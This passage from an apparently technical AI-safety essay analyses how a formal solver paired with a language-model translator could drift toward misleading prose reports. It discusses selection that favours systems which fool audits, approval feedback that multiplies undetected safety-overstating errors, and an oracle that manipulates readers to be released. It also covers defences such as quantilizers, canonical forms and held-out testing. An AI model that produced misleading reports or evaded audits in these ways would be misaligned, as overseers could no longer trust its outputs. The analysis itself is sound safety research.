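With eight options, a single choice can't raise the failure rate more than eightfold. That limit no longer applies if developers save the choices and later train the solver on them, because the choices then become a reward for translated text. Seven choices among eight options, which a popular product could collect in seconds, contain 21 bits. When β is one in a million, that is enough that the earlier *k*-bit bound no longer limits the failure rate.

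Readers' preferences can also change. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes a simple simulation in which an algorithm's recommendations alter what its user likes, which can make optimizing the measure harmful to the goal. Similarly, people who often read descriptions of bridges that mention no restrictions may start to see an honest list of conditions as a sign of a poor design. A test of readers' judgement before deployment would miss this change.

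### Redesigning the solver after audits

The weakest channel is selection between versions of the solver. Developers audit a version's translated outputs, reject that version if they find problems, and build another. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They acknowledge that it biases the process towards systems that fool the audit, but consider it weaker and less worrying than pressure inside training, which acts far more often.

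Training gives feedback far more often than audits do. Ten pass-or-fail audits return at most ten bits, whereas the standard training run in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments had 500 steps with a batch size of 256, or at least 128,000 scores.

But a few rounds of redesign can still matter when good versions are rare. Suppose 80 per cent of possible versions have a serious flaw, and the audit catches 90 per cent of the flawed versions and passes all the good ones. Developers who keep trying until a version passes will end up with a flawed solver 29 per cent of the time. If 98 per cent of possible versions are flawed, that rises to 83 per cent. This happens even if developers pick each new version at random and don't train any of them to pass.

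Developers use what they know about people when they redesign the score, so real redesigns aren't random. If they penalize each hypothesis because readers lose track of long lists, they repeat the earlier mistake of rewarding brevity. The solver moves the wind limit into the definition, and the omission rate rises from 0.5 to 20 per cent after a single change. The new rule contains no facts about human psychology, although the developers needed some to write it. Therefore, if developers can rewrite the score however they like after each audit, counting audits underestimates how much the solver can learn through this channel.

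### How independent an audit can be

Kumar and Garrabrant use the example of a transit network to explain why an audit of a human-blind solver is more trustworthy. Developers want an advanced system to design a network for a new city, so they first test the system on made-up cities, and its designs look good. If the system has no model of human approval, this is strong evidence that the designs are good, because the auditors' judgement is largely independent of the process that produced them. A system with such a model may have put some of its effort into making the designs look good.

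Suppose half the possible designs are good, and auditors accept 95 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. About 90 per cent of accepted designs are then good. If the system learns to make bad designs look good, so that auditors accept 80 per cent of them, only about 54 per cent of accepted designs are good. The auditors are as careful as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject.

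The solver-translator setup gets only part of this benefit. A human-blind solver keeps its designs independent of the auditors' judgement, but auditors who can't read the formal output have to rely on the translator's description. Because the translator learned to write from people, its mistakes may sound convincing even if the underlying design isn't built to persuade.

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that no task is completely free of information about the people who set it. People use transit systems, so the specification for one has to describe some of their needs. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. A formal specification for a footbridge would similarly reveal how much pedestrians weigh and how closely they stand.

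Most of that information is harmless here, since a pedestrian's weight gives no clue about which definitions a language model will misread. A library of formal mathematics could reveal more, because people chose its definitions and organized its theorems, and the translator probably trained on it. A solver that uses the library could learn which constructions are rare, and translators may well make more errors on those. Without feedback, though, nothing rewards the solver for exploiting this.

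Paul Christiano raised a broader objection in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He was considering a system that learns to predict what a person would say because this is easier than learning to answer questions honestly. Hiding information about people might prevent that, but he expects some of it to leak through the things people make, which reveal how they reason and which concepts they find natural. He is uneasy about any method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, and compares it to "security through obscurity", where a system is secure only as long as nobody learns how it works.

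Christiano's system, however, answers people's questions and gets feedback on its answers. He argues that this training provides enough information to infer how people conceive of the world, even if developers hide everything else. A solver doesn't receive that information if its developers reward only a formal score or train it only on answers that nobody reads. Christiano also concedes that hiding information would defeat his specific arguments for why honest answers are hard to train, and says he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

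His objection still applies to anyone who relies on the solver's ignorance for long. A more capable solver can infer more from the same leaked information, so leakage that was safe with one version may not be safe with the next. It is also hard to check what a solver has learned about people. A comment under Christiano's essay describes a possible test, using a second model to extract facts about people from the solver's internal states. But if the second model has already learned those facts, its correct answers don't show that the solver has learned them too. If it hasn't, it may need a lot of training before it can recognize them.

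Christiano prefers defences that work like a secret key, which keeps a lock secure even when the lock's design is public. For example, he suggests adding other machine-learning systems to the training process, so that its complexity grows along with the system being trained. Developers could do something similar by occasionally replacing the translator with a newly trained one, so that whatever the solver had learned about the old translator's quirks would be useless. This wouldn't help with mistakes that all such translators make, like omitting conditions hidden in definitions.

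Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a different objection with Garrabrant in 2021. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on where its feedback comes from. A system for physics can learn little about people even if people help to train it, while a system for marketing has to model them wherever its feedback comes from. On this view, a solver that designs bridges would be fairly safe even with some human feedback.

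Garrabrant replied that people who oversee a system's reasoning inevitably reveal a lot about themselves through their feedback. Shah accepted this for tasks like physics, where he guessed, with an admittedly made-up number, that feedback on the reasoning might multiply the system's information about people by ten. For sales or marketing, he guessed it would add about 1 per cent. This strengthens the case for closing feedback channels in this design, because the less a task reveals about people, the larger the share of the solver's information about them that comes from feedback.

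By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become oversight. He argued that it is easier to check that a system isn't thinking about people at all than to tell whether one that does is trying to manipulate them. Shah agreed that avoiding human models might be safer for systems somewhat beyond human ability. He thought it might be more dangerous for much more capable systems, because a system pursuing resources would have a reason to learn about people by itself.

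The bridge example suggests that feedback matters more for mistranslation than facts about people do. A solver that has no facts about people can still learn from approval alone to produce misleading reports. If a solver has picked up a few such facts but gets no feedback, it has no incentive to use them against its translator. This doesn't settle whether human-blind systems are a good approach to AI safety in general.

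### What approval does to the errors

Feedback can change the kind of translation errors as well as their number. Without feedback, whether a mistranslation pleases readers depends mostly on the translator's own habits. Feedback based on readers' approval favours the mistakes they like and removes the ones they dislike.

Suppose that, of 1,000 reports on bridge designs, 20 contain a material error that makes the bridge sound safer than it is, 20 contain one that makes it sound more dangerous, and the rest are accurate. Readers approve 80 per cent of the reports that overstate safety, 20 per cent of those that understate it and 60 per cent of the accurate ones. Developers keep the designs whose reports readers approve and train the solver to imitate those designs. For simplicity, assume that the solver reproduces the approved mix exactly and that the translator always describes the same design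 in the same way.

| Rounds of training | Errors that overstate safety, per 1,000 reports | Errors that understate safety, per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 270 | Almost none |

After three rounds, the total error rate has risen only from 4.0 to 4.8 per cent, which a routine test could easily miss. But dangerous errors have more than doubled, and errors that would lead people to reject a safe bridge have nearly vanished. After ten rounds, more than a quarter of all reports overstate safety, even though the solver never aims to deceive anyone.

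Readers' complaints would give the developers a false sense of progress, because complaints could fall steadily while the number of dangerous reports rises. People complain about errors they notice, such as a report that contradicts itself, and approval feedback tends to eliminate those. It leaves errors that readers can't detect, and makes them more common if those errors make a design more attractive.

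The direction of the solver's drift depends on what the readers reward. A panel of cautious engineers might prefer reports that list every possible condition, including some that don't apply, and the solver would drift towards designs that the translator describes too pessimistically. Bazzani and Mossing's judge penalized false claims, which led to vagueness instead of exaggeration. Predicting the errors of a solver that gets feedback therefore requires studying its readers as well as its translator.

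## Tests that still hold for a solver's actual outputs

Developers can avoid most of the uncertainty about selection by testing the translator on the solver's actual outputs. They finish training the solver, freeze it, give it a random sample of the problems that users will pose, and have experts compare each translation with its formal output. The test distribution is then the solver's output distribution *Q*, so the amplification factor is 1. If the experts find no material errors in 3,000 translations, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, regardless of how hard the solver searches.

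The sample has to come from the end of the process. If the solver generates 10,000 candidates and delivers the best one, experts should grade only the winners. If readers then choose among several reports, experts should grade only the chosen reports. Showing that the worst-case failure rate of a best-of-10,000 solver is below 1 per cent would take 3 million tests without a failure on ordinary candidates, but only 300 on winners. The solver still has to generate 3 million candidates to produce 300 winners, but computing time is usually much cheaper than experts' time.

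This limit applies to one solver, one translator and one mix of problems. Retraining the solver changes *Q*. If retraining makes no output more than twice as likely, the limit only doubles, to 1 in 500. But developers can rarely show that a solver meets that condition if it builds its outputs through search.

Harder problems have a similar effect. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test problems were hard, and all 30 gave clean results. The failure rate on hard problems could still be 10 per cent. If half the problems users later bring are hard, the overall failure rate could be 5 per cent, fifty times the tested limit of 0.1 per cent.

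A new translator needs a new test even if it is better on average. *Beyond Compilation* describes an agent that translated 227 textbook statements into Lean. After the agent was given a search tool, 30 translations that had failed now passed, and 25 that had passed now failed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two runs of the same agent can also differ.

The test also provides weaker evidence if developers use its results to tune the solver. If they find three mistranslations, adjust the solver's score until those disappear, and rerun the same test, a clean result partly reflects the adjustments.

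### Grading the translations

A grader only has to decide whether the prose means the same as the formal text. This is much easier than judging whether a bridge is well designed or understanding how the solver found the design, but people disagree about whether the two texts match even for short textbook statements.

In *Beyond Compilation*, three blinded reviewers judged 59 attempts by the prover Aristotle to state textbook results in Lean. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 per cent of them. On 69 translations that a model judge had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70 to 75 per cent. Some disagreements were about what counts as faithful. For example, one Lean statement left a property of a function implicit because the function's type already guaranteed it, and only one of the three reviewers accepted this.

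Reviewers also missed real errors. In one case, most of them accepted a statement that was missing the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b*, and a check in Lean confirmed that the statement was false without it. Dropped hypotheses are among the main errors that a test of the translator needs to catch.

Language models can take over some of the grading. A rule requiring approval from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the reviewers' majority verdict on 54 of the 59 cases. Gemini added little as the second judge, since it also approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 approved. Human audits of another system's translations imply that the two judges together missed about 9 per cent of its errors and rejected about 9 per cent of its faithful translations.

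Missing 9 per cent of errors would raise the limit from a clean test only slightly. The false rejections cause more trouble when errors are rare. If a fraction *e* of translations are wrong, and a judge accepts a fraction *m* of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction *f* of the correct ones, then

share of rejections that are real errors = *e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

With *f* and *m* both at 10 per cent, 79 per cent of rejections are real errors when 30 per cent of translations are wrong, but fewer than 1 in 100 are when 1 in 1,000 translations is wrong. At the lower error rate, a test of 3,000 translations would produce about 300 false alarms and three real errors, which people would have to sort out. Reviewers who disagree on a quarter of such cases can't reliably support a claim about an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Clear written rules about which errors are material would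 help.

These measurements come from translation into Lean, but comparing a formal text with prose is much the same task whichever was written first. A superhuman solver's outputs would change the task more, because a grader might have to trace one word through thousands of lines of new definitions. If graders can't compare 60 of 3,000 outputs with their translations, the test can't rule out a failure rate of 2 per cent, even if the other 2,940 translations are perfect.

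Graders may also approve an output that they mistakenly think they understand. Developers can check for this by planting known errors and counting how many the graders find, but the test covers only the kinds of error that the developers thought to plant.

### Searching for failures with a learned guide

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 50 wrong reports in 50,000, which may be too many for bridges. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, experts would have to grade 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. They could instead concentrate on the outputs most likely to go wrong.

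Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for rare failures in a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid the walls. A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, which gave too few failures to train a predictor. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained the predictor on failures from throughout the training process, then used it to pick the riskiest of many random starting positions. In the median case, they found a failure in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car.

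The same predictor can help estimate the failure rate. Testers sample risky situations more often and weight them less to compensate, so a situation they test ten times as often counts a tenth as much. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car.

Developers of a translator could train a predictor on the mistakes of smaller or earlier translators. Suppose the current translator gets 1 in 10,000 outputs wrong, and the predictor flags 1 per cent of outputs, which include 90 per cent of the errors. Experts who grade 300 flagged outputs would find about three errors, as many as they would find by grading 27,000 random outputs.

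Uesato and colleagues note that guided testing depends on weaker systems failing in related ways. If the current translator has a new weakness and the flagged outputs include only 10 per cent of its errors, 300 gradings will turn up no errors 74 per cent of the time. Weighting keeps the estimated error rate correct on average, but the estimate from a limited sample will usually be too low. Finding no errors is therefore weak evidence that the translator is safe, though any errors found are very useful for repairing it. The researchers suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the testing required.

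### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

A test without failures can still include designs that the translator could easily have described wrongly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a translator that described a design correctly once might leave out a condition on the next attempt. The probability of such an omission varies between designs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale. They measured how likely each query in a sample was to produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and converted each probability *p* into the score −ln(−ln *p*). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores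 and extended it.

Suppose a translator has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of dropping a condition on each of the worst 1 in 100 outputs, and at least a 1 per cent chance on each of the worst 1 in 1,000. Extending the line through these two points gives 4.6 per cent for the worst 1 in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst 1 in 100,000.

Such a forecast could also lower the upper limit on the failure rate under best-of-*N* selection, because the winner can't be more likely to be mistranslated than the worst of the *N* candidates. If the figures above came from ordinary candidates, picking the best of 100,000 would give a failure rate of at most about 16 per cent. This is a little above 13 per cent because the worst of 100,000 candidates is sometimes unusually bad. The earlier formula, which uses only the average failure rate, would put the limit above 90 per cent.

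Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of the single worst query, 34 per cent of forecasts were too low. These errors are large for a safety guarantee, but an estimate within a factor of ten is much better than no estimate of the tail.

The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers didn't test it when the distributions differ. It can therefore extend a test to more outputs of the same kind but not to harder problems. It also needs a failure probability for every output. Estimating this by translating 1,000 outputs 100 times each would mean grading 100,000 translations. If developers know what the wrong translation would look like, such as a bridge report without the wind limit, they can read its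 probability directly from the model. This takes far less work but covers only errors they anticipated.

### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

Some failures are too rare to appear even as near misses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

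One group of methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then reweighted the results as Uesato and colleagues had done. Another method, which did not need to find such an input, recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each one into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token. Both approaches beat random sampling, and searching for inputs tended to work better.

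In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both methods. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Combining the parts tended to overestimate the probabilities, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice.

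Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage, so nine stages with a survival rate of one in ten give 1 in a billion. When the researchers penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when they penalized underestimates heavily, because its errors tended to be overestimates. Someone assessing a translator for bridge designs might therefore prefer recombination.

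If developers could reliably estimate that ε was 1 in a billion, they would know that a solver picking the best of a million candidates had a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent. But both studies used models with no more than four layers and events of a single token. A mistranslation is a property of a whole text, and these methods need a formal rule for recognizing the event. If developers had a program that recognized every mistranslation, they could run it on each report instead of estimating ε.

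### Reusing a hidden test set

Developers will want to test each new version of the solver or translator, but realistic problems may be scarce, so they may have to reuse them. Dwork and colleagues showed that reusing test data can inflate measured accuracy. They used random data, in which nothing could predict the labels better than chance. They selected variables that looked useful in both a training set and a holdout set, built a classifier from them and tested it on the same holdout set. The classifier scored over 63 per cent, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

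Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each test reveals. To use it here, developers would randomly divide their problems into an open set and a hidden set. Evaluators would grade each new version on both, and a program would compare the two failure rates. If the rates differed by less than a threshold with random noise added, the program would return only the open set's rate, which the developers already knew. If they differed by more, it would return the hidden set's rate, also with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget. Once the budget ran out, it would stop answering.

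In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The number of versions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them use any of the budget. But the required size grows with the inverse square of the error developers can tolerate. Measuring a failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take on the order of a million hidden problems, even if every constant in the formula were 1. With the constants in the proof, twenty tests and a budget of one would take about 11 billion, although Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use. Thresholdout is therefore better suited to detecting a rise of several percentage points in a failure rate than to confirming that the rate is tiny.

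Their second procedure, SparseValidate, suits rare errors better because it returns only a yes or no and limits how many tests can fail. Suppose a version passes if it makes no material errors on 3,000 hidden problems. A pass on the first audit puts the version's failure rate below 0.1 per cent. After twenty earlier audits, there are 2^20 possible sequences of verdicts, and the *k*-bit bound raises the limit to 0.56 per cent. If the developers commit to discarding the hidden set after a third failed audit, only 211 sequences are possible, and the limit is 0.28 per cent.

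A hidden set can therefore support many audits with a moderate loss of precision, even if the solver changes between them. Evaluators still have to grade each new version's translations, so reusing the set saves problems but not experts' time. The calculation also assumes that developers learn only the verdict. In practice they will want to read the failed translations, and should then move those problems to the open set and replace them with new ones.

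### Bounding a chain from tests of its parts

Sometimes nobody can test the whole chain, for example because different teams built the solver and the translator. Carmakers have the same problem with parts from different suppliers. Reeb, Patel and colleagues at Bosch developed a method for it in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022).

The method uses a simulation of the whole system and separate measurements of each real component. It first measures how far the simulated inputs differ from real ones. For the first component, it then finds the reweighting of the measured inputs that is consistent with this difference and produces outputs that differ most from the simulation's. That worst-case difference becomes the limit on the difference in the next component's inputs, and the process repeats for each remaining component. Finally, it finds the highest failure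 probability that the final difference allows.

In the solver-translator design, an older solver connected to the translator could serve as the simulation. The developers would then need to measure the new solver on real problems and the translator on a wide range of formal texts.

Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmark systems, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent. The method's limit on the failure rate was too low in only 2 of 160 runs. A standard confidence limit based on the simulation alone was too low in about two-thirds of the runs with unrepresentative inputs. But the new method's average limits ranged from 1.1 to 93 per cent, so many were too loose to be useful.

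The guarantee also requires the measured inputs to cover everything each component will receive, which is unlikely to hold for a superhuman solver's outputs. The method also needs a numerical measure of how much two collections of formal texts differ. A measure based on general similarity might treat "every fault has a restart procedure" and "one restart procedure clears every fault" as nearly identical, though a translator could handle one correctly and the other wrongly.

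Finally, information has to flow through the chain in one direction. If readers' reactions to the translations influence the solver, the last component's output becomes an input to an earlier one. Reeb and colleagues leave such loops to future work.

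## Limiting the solver's choice of output

Developers can also act before translation. They can restrict how the solver chooses its outputs, rewrite those outputs in a standard form, ask for shorter answers, or prevent the solver from learning from readers.

### Choosing at random from the top candidates

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule called a *quantilizer*. It ranks outputs from a trusted *base distribution* by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With 10,000 candidates and *q* = 1 per cent, it picks one of the best 100 at random.

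Within the top fraction, a quantilizer keeps the proportions of the base distribution and divides each probability by *q*, so that they add up to 1. Every output below the cut-off gets a probability of zero. No output therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, a limit that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also proves for outputs exactly at the cut-off. Adding up over the failure region gives

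failure rate after selection ≤ ε / *q*,

where ε is the translator's failure rate on the base distribution.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 per cent, the ceiling on the quantilizer's failure rate is 1 per cent. With the same translator, the best of 10,000 candidates could fail 63 per cent of the time. Drawing a million candidates doesn't raise the quantilizer's ceiling, because it then picks from the best 10,000.

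The ceiling holds whatever the score rewards. Even if the score came from readers who preferred misleading reports, the solver could make those reports at most a hundred times as common. But developers lose this protection if they train the solver on its own selections and treat the result as the next base distribution. With *q* = 10 per cent, four such rounds could make misleading reports up to 10,000 times as common.

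In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) show that the same rule, sampling from the top 1/*M* of candidates, maximizes a score when any output that becomes more than *M* times as likely as before is penalized. An output chosen this way scores higher than a random candidate with probability 1 − 1/(2*M*), which is 99.5 per cent for *M* = 100. Choosing the best of 100 candidates also makes no output more than 100 times as likely as before, but the chosen output beats a random candidate only 99.0 per cent of the time. The quantilizer therefore gets a slightly better score for the same risk, but it requires drawing more candidates.

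An output ranked at 99.5 per cent can still lack almost everything that makes a superhuman solver worth having. Suppose one candidate in a million is a bridge with a new kind of joint that halves the steel needed. A quantilizer with *q* = 1 per cent will deliver that bridge at most once in 10,000 attempts.

### Setting the fraction

A quantilizer protects against an error only if *q* is well above the error's base probability. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a base probability of 49 per cent each and true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a base probability of 2 per cent and a true value of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score, so a maximizer always picks it.

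A quantilizer with *q* = 50 per cent picks the bad output 4 per cent of the time and the best output otherwise, for an average value of 0.88. At *q* = 10 per cent the average drops to 0.80, and at *q* = 2 per cent the quantilizer is no better than the maximizer. Sampling from the base distribution gives an average of 0.74.

The example also shows why distance from the base distribution is by itself a poor guide to risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a small shift can concentrate probability on an error that was already fairly common, while a large shift may produce outputs that the score measures accurately. A developer who knows only *q* knows the worst case, but the actual failure rate may be far lower.

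*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for directly finding the best selection strength, which is how strongly the score influences the choice. HedgeTune beat ordinary best-of-*N* in the paper's experiments. To apply this to a translator, developers would have to grade translations at several selection strengths and stop increasing the strength before the errors outweighed the benefit of better designs.

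*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and Block, 2025) proves that best-of-*N* eventually exploits errors in the score as *N* grows. It proposes another alternative, an algorithm that penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the base distribution and whose guarantee does not weaken with more candidates. Sriraman and Block note that a well-tuned best-of-*N* mostly did better in practice, with either higher performance or fewer samples. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that uses only candidates and their scores must trade off finding good outputs against exposure to errors. Their theorems concern errors in the score, but a translation error that the score ignores raises the same difficulty.

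### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a robot that was supposed to hop forward got its score for leaning forward. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they beat a system that maximized the flawed score.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. One with *q* = 1 per cent clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. That task was pinball, with 380 recorded human games, so the top 1 per cent contained fewer than four to learn from.

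In Carey's theory, quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the part of the value that the score leaves out can do unlimited harm but only limited good. Mistranslation fits this description well, since a wrong report can make a good bridge useless or dangerous but rarely makes it better.

The guarantee covers one choice at a time. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A solver that assembles a bridge from ten parts has a similar problem. If it picks each part independently from the top 10 per cent, it can make some complete bridges 10 billion times as likely as they are under the base distribution. To avoid this, developers would have to apply the rule to complete designs, which means generating many and discarding nearly all of them.

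They would also need a base distribution, which a solver that builds its outputs through search may not have. Developers could use designs from a weaker solver, whose outputs experts can still grade, and use a stronger system only to rank them. The result would be safe but limited, because even the top 1 per cent of the weaker solver's bridge designs would be ordinary.

### Why a validity filter counts as selection

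Rejecting outputs that the formal checker doesn't accept is both a safety measure and a form of selection. If one candidate in 1,000 passes and ε is 1 in 10,000, the filter multiplies the ceiling on the failure rate by 1,000, to 10 per cent, before the solver compares any scores.

Applying a quantilizer to the candidates that pass multiplies the two factors together. With *q* = 1 per cent, their product is 100,000, and the ceiling exceeds 100 per cent.

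Developers might try to avoid this by counting the filter as part of the quantilizer. The solver would give invalid candidates the lowest score, draw from the top 1 per cent of all candidates, and return no answer if the draw is invalid. Only a tenth of that top 1 per cent is valid, so only one question in ten gets an answer. The chance that a question leads to a mistranslated report is now at most 1 per cent, but up to 10 per cent of the reports produced could still be wrong. Repeating the draw until a valid output appears does not help, because that is the same as filtering first.

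Measuring ε on valid candidates does help, provided the test problems are as hard as the ones users will bring. If experts find no errors in 30,000 valid candidates, a quantilizer with *q* = 1 per cent that draws only from valid candidates again has a ceiling of 1 per cent. The solver must generate about 30 million raw candidates to produce that many valid ones.

A useful filter has to change the outputs a lot. Russo proves that when a model learns to imitate its successful attempts exactly, the chi-squared divergence at each decision equals the relative improvement expected from that decision. When two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, imitating successes hardly changes the model and closes only 1 per cent of the gap to always choosing the better option. For a filter that raises the share of valid outputs from 0.1 to 100 per cent, the relative improvement and the divergence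 are both 999.

### Rewriting outputs in a standard form

A solver can usually express the same solution in many ways, such as by reordering hypotheses, renaming variables or hiding a condition inside a definition. The translator may handle some versions much better than others. A *canonical form* removes this choice. A fixed program rewrites every version of a solution into one standard text, and the translator receives only that text.

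In the earlier bridge example, moving a wind limit from a hypothesis into a definition raised the translator's omission rate from 0.5 to 20 per cent. If the program expands every definition that the solver introduced and lists all the conditions as hypotheses, the omission rate is 0.5 per cent for both versions. Readers' approval then no longer depends on which version the solver used, so training on that approval would not reward the solver for hiding the limit.

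Developers don't need to trust the program much, because it can produce a proof that the old and new statements are equivalent, and the formal checker can verify that proof. They should test the translator on the rewritten text. If the translator misreads the standard form of a solution, it will misread every version of that solution, whereas before it might have read some other wording correctly.

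In Karia and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on rigidly formatted formulas, which offers some support for standard forms. But rewriting a formula in that format, as short "or" clauses joined by "and", can make it enormous. For example, a statement that at least one of 20 pairs of conditions holds, "(A and B) or (C and D) or …", becomes more than a million clauses.

Expanding definitions has a similar drawback, because it puts more assumptions in the text and the translator may omit any of them. A sensible program would expand only the solver's own definitions and leave familiar ones from a standard library alone.

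For rich formal languages, no program can rewrite statements so that two of them get the same form exactly when they are equivalent. If a program could do this for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", anyone could check whether a statement is logically valid by comparing its standard form with that of a trivial truth such as "everything is identical to itself". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can decide validity for every statement. Computer programs can't all be standardized in this way either, because no general method can tell whether two of them always give the same output.

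Some simpler languages have complete canonical forms. Polynomials have one, with like terms combined and sorted, and so does the logic of "and", "or" and "not", though its standard forms can grow exponentially. In a language like Lean, developers can standardize names, order, units and new definitions, but the solver can still choose among equivalent statements that the standardizing program fails to match. If the solver gets feedback from readers, training may push it towards those statements.

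Proofs have the same problem. A learned shortener such as ProofOptimizer leaves the translator much less to get wrong, but it may turn two proofs of a theorem into two different short proofs, so the solver's choice of proof still matters. Favouring short proofs can also produce dense steps that are hard to explain.

Logicians have a more systematic procedure, *cut elimination*, which removes every use of a lemma from a proof. It can make proofs vastly longer, because a lemma used 1,000 times has to be proved 1,000 times. Readers also tend to need lemmas, which divide a long argument into parts with a recognizable purpose.

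Even a perfect canonical form would not limit the solver's choice between different solutions. If two bridge designs score equally well and one is harder to describe, the solver can still deliver either.

### Asking for less

The most reliable way to prevent translation errors is to give the translator very little to translate. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, a question-answering system that must choose from a fixed list of answers. The paper assumes that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and would choose any answer that could manipulate its readers into releasing it. It therefore proposes putting only safe answers on the list.

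If the solver can return only one of 32 answers, experts can write and check an English sentence for each answer in advance. A lookup table of these sentences then replaces the language model, and the solver can't find an untested output because every output has been checked. Each extra bit doubles the number of sentences to write and check. A list of 1,024 answers (10 bits) is still practical, but a 20-bit list would have about a million.

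The solver can still return the wrong answer if its problem was formalized incorrectly, and readers can learn only which of their own options is best. For example, a solver that picks one of 32 bridge designs supplied by engineers can't give them a design they hadn't considered.

Asking many short questions might recover the lost detail, since two hundred yes-or-no answers are enough to specify a fairly complex design. But verifying the meaning of each answer doesn't verify the meaning of the complete design, which somebody still has to explain. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a related worry about manipulation. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, two systems could each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. They recommend questions that can be split into parts, with each answer verified before the next question. A formal solver suits this rule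 unusually well because it can supply a proof with every answer.

Numbers are a useful intermediate format because a template such as "The maximum safe load is ___ kilonewtons" prevents the translator from changing the unit or adding a claim. But the template also leaves out anything its author didn't expect to matter, such as a maximum wind speed.

Developers can also have the translator describe a theorem but not its proof. This removes most of the text but still tells the reader what was proved. If a one-line statement is about as risky as a single proof step, this cuts the chance of an error in the earlier 1,000-step example from 97 to 0.35 per cent. However, the reader gets no explanation of why the theorem is true, which is much of what mathematicians want from a proof.

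If people write the theorem's statement before the solver starts, they can also check its English version in advance, and the solver's choice of proof can't change that version. Selection can still occur because the solver succeeds on some statements more often than others, as happened with the misstated problems in *Formal Conjectures*.

For an engineering design, the reader usually needs more than a statement that some bridge meets the specification. The solver could send its drawings straight to the machines that make the parts, so nobody would have to translate them. But people would then approve a bridge based on a few proven properties, and even a perfect translation would omit any danger outside those properties.

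### Keeping readers out of the reward

The remaining measures cut the feedback channels described earlier. In the simplest version, developers reward the solver using only the formal checker and the formal score, and never train it together with the translator or on readers' ratings. They can still train the translator on the solver's outputs, because information then flows only from the solver to the translator.

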